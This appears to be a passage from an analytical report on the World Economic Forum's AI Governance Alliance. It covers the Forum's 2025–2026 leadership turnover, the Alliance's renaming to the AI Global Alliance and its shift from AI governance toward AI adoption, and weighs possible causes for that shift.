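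However, Rwanda can also take part in international work on AI outside the Alliance. Bengio and colleagues record that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, the three countries with ministers on the Alliance's committee, all did so. So did Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and the Philippines, as well as China and the EU, which have no official on the committee. The panel only gives technical feedback, and the report does not recommend policies, so the Alliance may still be useful to a minister who wants to discuss policy as well as the science.

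The case for the Alliance is stronger for companies that use AI but do not build it. A bank that buys a customer assistant has no use for a threshold on biological weapons, and the UK institute is unlikely to test its product. The Alliance's playbook and its reports on agents are meant for such companies. But NIST's framework is also meant for them, and unlike the Alliance's reports, it has a documented user, Workday.

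Conveners may also influence which subjects governments take up, and how they think about them, long before anyone writes a rule. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) sets out four questions for research on how non-state groups affect AI rules: what the groups want, whether they have access to the process, whether they use it, and whether the rules change as a result. The Alliance plainly has access to ministers, and its members take part in large numbers, but whether rules have changed as a result is still unknown.

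Influence of this kind is possible. Tallberg and colleagues cite early findings that civil society organisations helped promote fundamental rights in the making of EU AI policy. Those groups had a definite goal and a particular set of rules to influence. The Alliance mostly offers general advice to any interested government, which makes any effect harder to achieve and much harder to detect.

They also cite research on "ethics washing", in which companies sign up to non-binding principles while avoiding regulation. Companies could easily do this through the Alliance, because membership has no published obligations. But Google and Microsoft have also accepted outside audits and agreements with government institutes, so for them joining the Alliance has not replaced more demanding commitments.

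The order of events does not suggest that the Alliance led to the United Nations' new independent scientific panel on AI. The Presidio Recommendations had proposed that policy-makers consider a global governance initiative, but the Forum acknowledged when it launched the Alliance that the UN already had proposals of its own.

A convener's influence may not show up in documents. In *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) instead used interviews to study two projects by the Partnership on AI: its governance of Facebook's competition to detect deepfakes, and its own guidelines for AI-generated media. Leibowicz interviewed 13 people from organisations that had taken part and ten policy-makers who had not, partly because outsiders might be more critical. Leibowicz had worked on both projects and so was not a neutral observer, but this may have helped people to speak openly. Leibowicz notes that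 little first-hand research exists on whether such collaborations affect technology in practice.

A similar study of the Alliance could start with Microsoft's agreement with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which covers the security of AI agents and safety in South-East Asian languages. Microsoft's Brad Smith and Singapore's minister Josephine Teo both sit on the steering committee. They may have first discussed the agreement there, or their staff may have arranged it without the Forum's help. Microsoft does not mention the Alliance in its account of the agreement, but the people who negotiated it would know whether the Forum played a part.

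## The Forum's leadership crisis and the Alliance's change of name and aim

The Forum's founder, its interim chair and its chief executive all left between April 2025 and February 2026. At some point between September 2025 and May 2026, the AI Governance Alliance became the AI Global Alliance, and its stated aim is now to spread the use of AI. The Alliance had begun to change direction before the leadership crisis, which weakens the connection that the timing suggests.

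### Schwab's resignation and the inquiry

Klaus Schwab resigned as chair with immediate effect in April 2025. In the World Economic Forum's (2025) announcement of 21 April, he referred to his age and mentioned no dispute. The board made its vice-chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, interim chair and set up a committee to find a permanent one.

The next day the Forum announced an inquiry into a whistleblower letter that The Wall Street Journal had obtained. The letter accused the Schwab family of misusing the Forum's resources and raised concerns about its workplace culture, according to Straight Arrow News' *Whistleblower accuses World Economic Forum founder Schwab of misconduct*. A spokesperson for the family denied the claims and said Schwab planned to sue the people responsible for them.

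The inquiry soon led to a public dispute between Schwab and the board. In July, *World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab and his wife cashed in* (Lazarus, 2025) reported that investigators had questioned more than $1 million of the couple's travel expenses. Schwab accused the board of leaking details of the investigation, according to Bloomberg's *World Economic Forum Clears Schwab, Names Fink as Co-Chair* (2025).

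On 15 August the board largely cleared Schwab. The World Economic Forum (2025) reported "no evidence of material wrongdoing" by him and no evidence of any misconduct by his wife, Hilde. The board did find "minor irregularities", which it blamed on an unclear boundary between personal contributions and the Forum's operations. It didn't describe them or say how much money they involved. It also expressed regret that some employees had felt badly treated, and promised stronger governance.

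Brabeck-Letmathe resigned as the inquiry ended. The Forum's *Leadership and Governance* page dates his resignation to 12 August, three days before the announcement. Two existing trustees replaced him as interim co-chairs: Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche. *Statement from Larry Fink and André Hoffmann* commits them to promoting cooperation, open markets and more widely shared prosperity, and does not mention AI.

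### The chief executive leaves too

Børge Brende, the Forum's president and chief executive since 2017, resigned on 26 February 2026. He said it was the right moment for the Forum to continue its work "without distractions", but did not say what the distractions were (World Economic Forum, 2026). The co-chairs added that an independent review by outside lawyers was complete and had found no concerns beyond those already disclosed, but they did not say what the review was about.

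Brende had faced pressure over his contacts with the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to the Associated Press' *World Economic Forum head to resign over Epstein ties* (2026). Aaj News' *CEO of World Economic Forum quits after Epstein ties scrutinised* (2026) reported that US Justice Department disclosures showed the two men had three business dinners and exchanged emails and text messages.

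Alois Zwinggi, who had held senior jobs at the Forum since 2010, became interim president and chief executive. It is not entirely clear whether he is still interim. The World Economic Forum's *Alois Zwinggi* profile omits "interim" from his title, but its *Our leadership and governance* page includes it. Searches found no announcement of a permanent appointment.

On 4 December 2026, the Forum's board voted unanimously to offer the post of permanent chair to Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). She will start in the second half of March 2027, and Fink and Hoffmann will stay until then. Her time at the Forum might be short, because she is also interested in running for president of France in April, according to media reports cited in *EZB-Präsidentin Christine Lagarde ist neue WEF-Chefin*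 (Hotz, 2026).

Lagarde told the central bank's staff that she wanted to help address geopolitical, economic, technological and climate challenges, according to The Brussels Times' *Christine Lagarde elected president of World Economic Forum* (2026). Her reference to technological challenges is about as close as any of the Forum's new leaders came to mentioning AI in their statements on taking over, but it is too brief to suggest a plan for the Alliance.

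### The Alliance kept its staff and its pace

The people who run the Alliance stayed on through the turmoil. Cathy Li was the Forum's head of "AI, Data and Metaverse" in January 2024 and was still listed under that title in its 2024–25 list of executives. By September 2025 she was head of the Centre for AI Excellence, according to the World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025), and she still holds that post. Stephan Mergenthaler, the Forum's chief technology officer, had "Head of Artificial Intelligence" in his title in the 2024–25 list. He co-signed the forewords to Alliance reports in January and May 2026, including the World Economic Forum's *Proof over Promise* (2026).

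The Forum probably created the centre around the middle of 2025, since it does not appear in the executives' titles for 2024–25. This is the clearest organisational change at the Alliance after Schwab left, but it gave Li a bigger title and did not bring in a new boss with different ideas.

The Forum's board also changed less than the headlines suggested. Every trustee on the Forum's 2024–25 list except Brabeck-Letmathe was still on the board in September 2026. The Forum's partners page gives only the current members of the Alliance's steering committee, so it is unknown whether that committee changed.

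The Alliance held a community meeting in San Francisco in June 2025, during the inquiry. The Forum's timeline lists no equivalent meeting for the first half of 2026, although the timeline might be incomplete.

Papers appeared at almost the same rate before and after April 2025, with 15 in the 22 months from June 2023 and ten in the 14 months to June 2026. The timeline has five titles for the first period and ten for the second because it counts each series as one title. Two of the first five were series, one of three papers and one of nine.

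The timeline lists no Alliance publications between January and September 2025. The leadership crisis probably did not cause this gap, which began three months before Schwab resigned. A longer gap, from January to October 2024, came when the Forum's leadership was stable.

### When the name changed

The Forum still used the name "AI Governance Alliance" in September 2025, when it published the playbook on responsible AI. The earliest dated use of "AI Global Alliance" that searches found is in the Forum's May 2026 report on AI agents. So the Alliance changed its name during those eight months, after Fink and Hoffmann took over and possibly before Brende left.

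This is hard to narrow down because the Forum has applied the new name to the past. Its timeline lists the "Launch of the AI Global Alliance" in June 2023, when no group had that name, and nothing on the page indicates that there had been another name. Both names also shorten to AIGA, so the abbreviation doesn't show which one was in use.

### From responsible development to "global adoption"

Two of the Alliance's three original areas of work concerned AI safety and governance. The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also set out the Forum's aim of giving poorer countries access to the technology, so wider use was always part of the plan.

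On its "about" page, the Alliance now gives its aim as "the global adoption of AI that is transparent, accountable, and aligned with societal needs" and promises help with "innovation, efficiency, and growth". The description does not include the word "safe". On the home page, the World Economic Forum lists four purposes for adopting AI: transforming industries, strengthening national competitiveness, enhancing governance and unlocking innovation.

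The reversal is only partial, since the Forum still wants companies to adopt responsible AI and the home page mentions technical standards for the "safe development" of advanced systems. The new aim also closely resembles that of the Forum's older Global AI Action Alliance, which set out in 2021 to speed the adoption of trusted AI, so the period when the Forum put governance first may turn out to have been the exception.

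Two of the seven current workstreams are still about governance and safety. One brings together policy-makers and regulators. The other, on "frontier" (most advanced) systems, brings together chief scientists and AI producers to develop technical guardrails. The Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* page lists the May 2026 report on agents among that workstream's publications. The report credits the "Safe Systems and Technologies" working group, so the workstream may be the same group, renamed with "frontier" in place of "safe".

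The other five workstreams cover industries, regional competitiveness, "AI-first" companies, energy, and MINDS, an award scheme for successful uses of AI. Governance and safety are therefore still part of the Alliance's work, but a smaller share of it than before.

### The reports by subject

The Forum's reports page shows a similar pattern, with 12 titles dated since January 2025 if the series of industry papers counts as one.

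| Main subject | Titles | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Business adoption | 5 | AI in particular industries (a series), winners of the MINDS award, reorganising companies around AI, AI in Asia, "AI-first" companies |
| Governance | 3 | The playbook on responsible AI, and two reports on evaluating and authorising AI agents |
| National competitiveness | 3 | Regional cooperation, national investment strategies, and AI infrastructure |
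| Energy | 1 | Reducing AI's energy use and using AI to improve energy systems |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. The second report on agents has "adoption" in its title, but it mostly covers what a company should let an agent do and who is accountable. The report on Asia could go under national competitiveness instead. If the nine original industry papers counted separately, business adoption would have 13 of 20 titles.

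Governance is a minority subject by any of these counts. The World Economic Forum lists seven older titles on the same page. Most of them are about governance or ethics, and none is mainly about energy or national competitiveness.

Although the Forum wants people to adopt AI, in the May 2026 report it advises companies to check whether they need an agent at all, because simpler software can be safer and easier to maintain. It also suggests that they start with tasks where mistakes are minor and reversible. This advice is useful to companies that buy AI, but most of the newer reports offer little help in deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release, a question closer to the subject of the Presidio AI Framework.

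### Three possible explanations

Searches found no announcement or official explanation of the new name. They also found no statement from the Forum's leaders, its staff or the Alliance's members linking the change to the crisis, requests from companies or politics. The new name came after Schwab's resignation in April 2025, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

The leadership crisis is the weakest of the three explanations for the change of aim. In January 2025, while Schwab was still chair, the Alliance launched its industry papers as a guide for businesses and governments "to adopt and scale" AI, as Digitalisation World's *Advancing AI transformation* reported. The Forum launched the MINDS scheme alongside them, and the first report on national competitiveness came out the same month. The main new themes, except energy, were therefore in place three months before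 he left, under the same staff who run the Alliance today. The crisis could still have affected the new name, since new leaders often like to rename things, but nobody seems to have said that it did.

Demand from companies fits the dates better. Of the 12 titles since January 2025, 11 credit a consultancy as the Forum's collaborator: Accenture on five, Bain & Company and Capgemini on two each, and Kearney and KPMG on one each. These firms earn money by helping clients adopt AI, so a report on how to do it is good advertising for them. The Forum depends on companies for most of its revenue, so it also has a reason to write about what they want to read.

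The foreword to the May 2026 report contains some direct evidence that members influence the choice of subject. In it, Li, Mergenthaler and Capgemini's Volker Darius wrote that the report came about because working group members understood what agents could do but struggled to define what they should be allowed to do. That report was about governance, so demand from companies does not always push the Alliance towards promoting AI. Consultancies also helped write the first papers in January 2024, when governance was still the main subject, so their involvement can't explain the change by itself. Their clients may have wanted different things by 2025, though, when many more of them were trying to use AI.

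The third possibility is that the Alliance followed a change in government priorities. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The word "governance" may have become less attractive to an organisation that wants ministers and chief executives at its meetings. The reports on national investment and infrastructure also suit governments that worry about depending on foreign AI.

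However, the January 2025 reports came out before either institute changed its name, so the renamings cannot have prompted the reports. The renamings might have encouraged the Alliance to change its own name later, but the comparison is loose, since the Alliance dropped "governance" and never had "safety" in its name. A new name also need not mean different work, as the UK institute still tests advanced models.

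Business interest in using AI most likely changed the Alliance's work from January 2025 or earlier, and the name was changed later to match, perhaps partly because of the political climate. The evidence for this is circumstantial. The explanation would be more convincing if a member had publicly asked for the change, and less so if it emerged that Fink or Hoffmann had ordered it.
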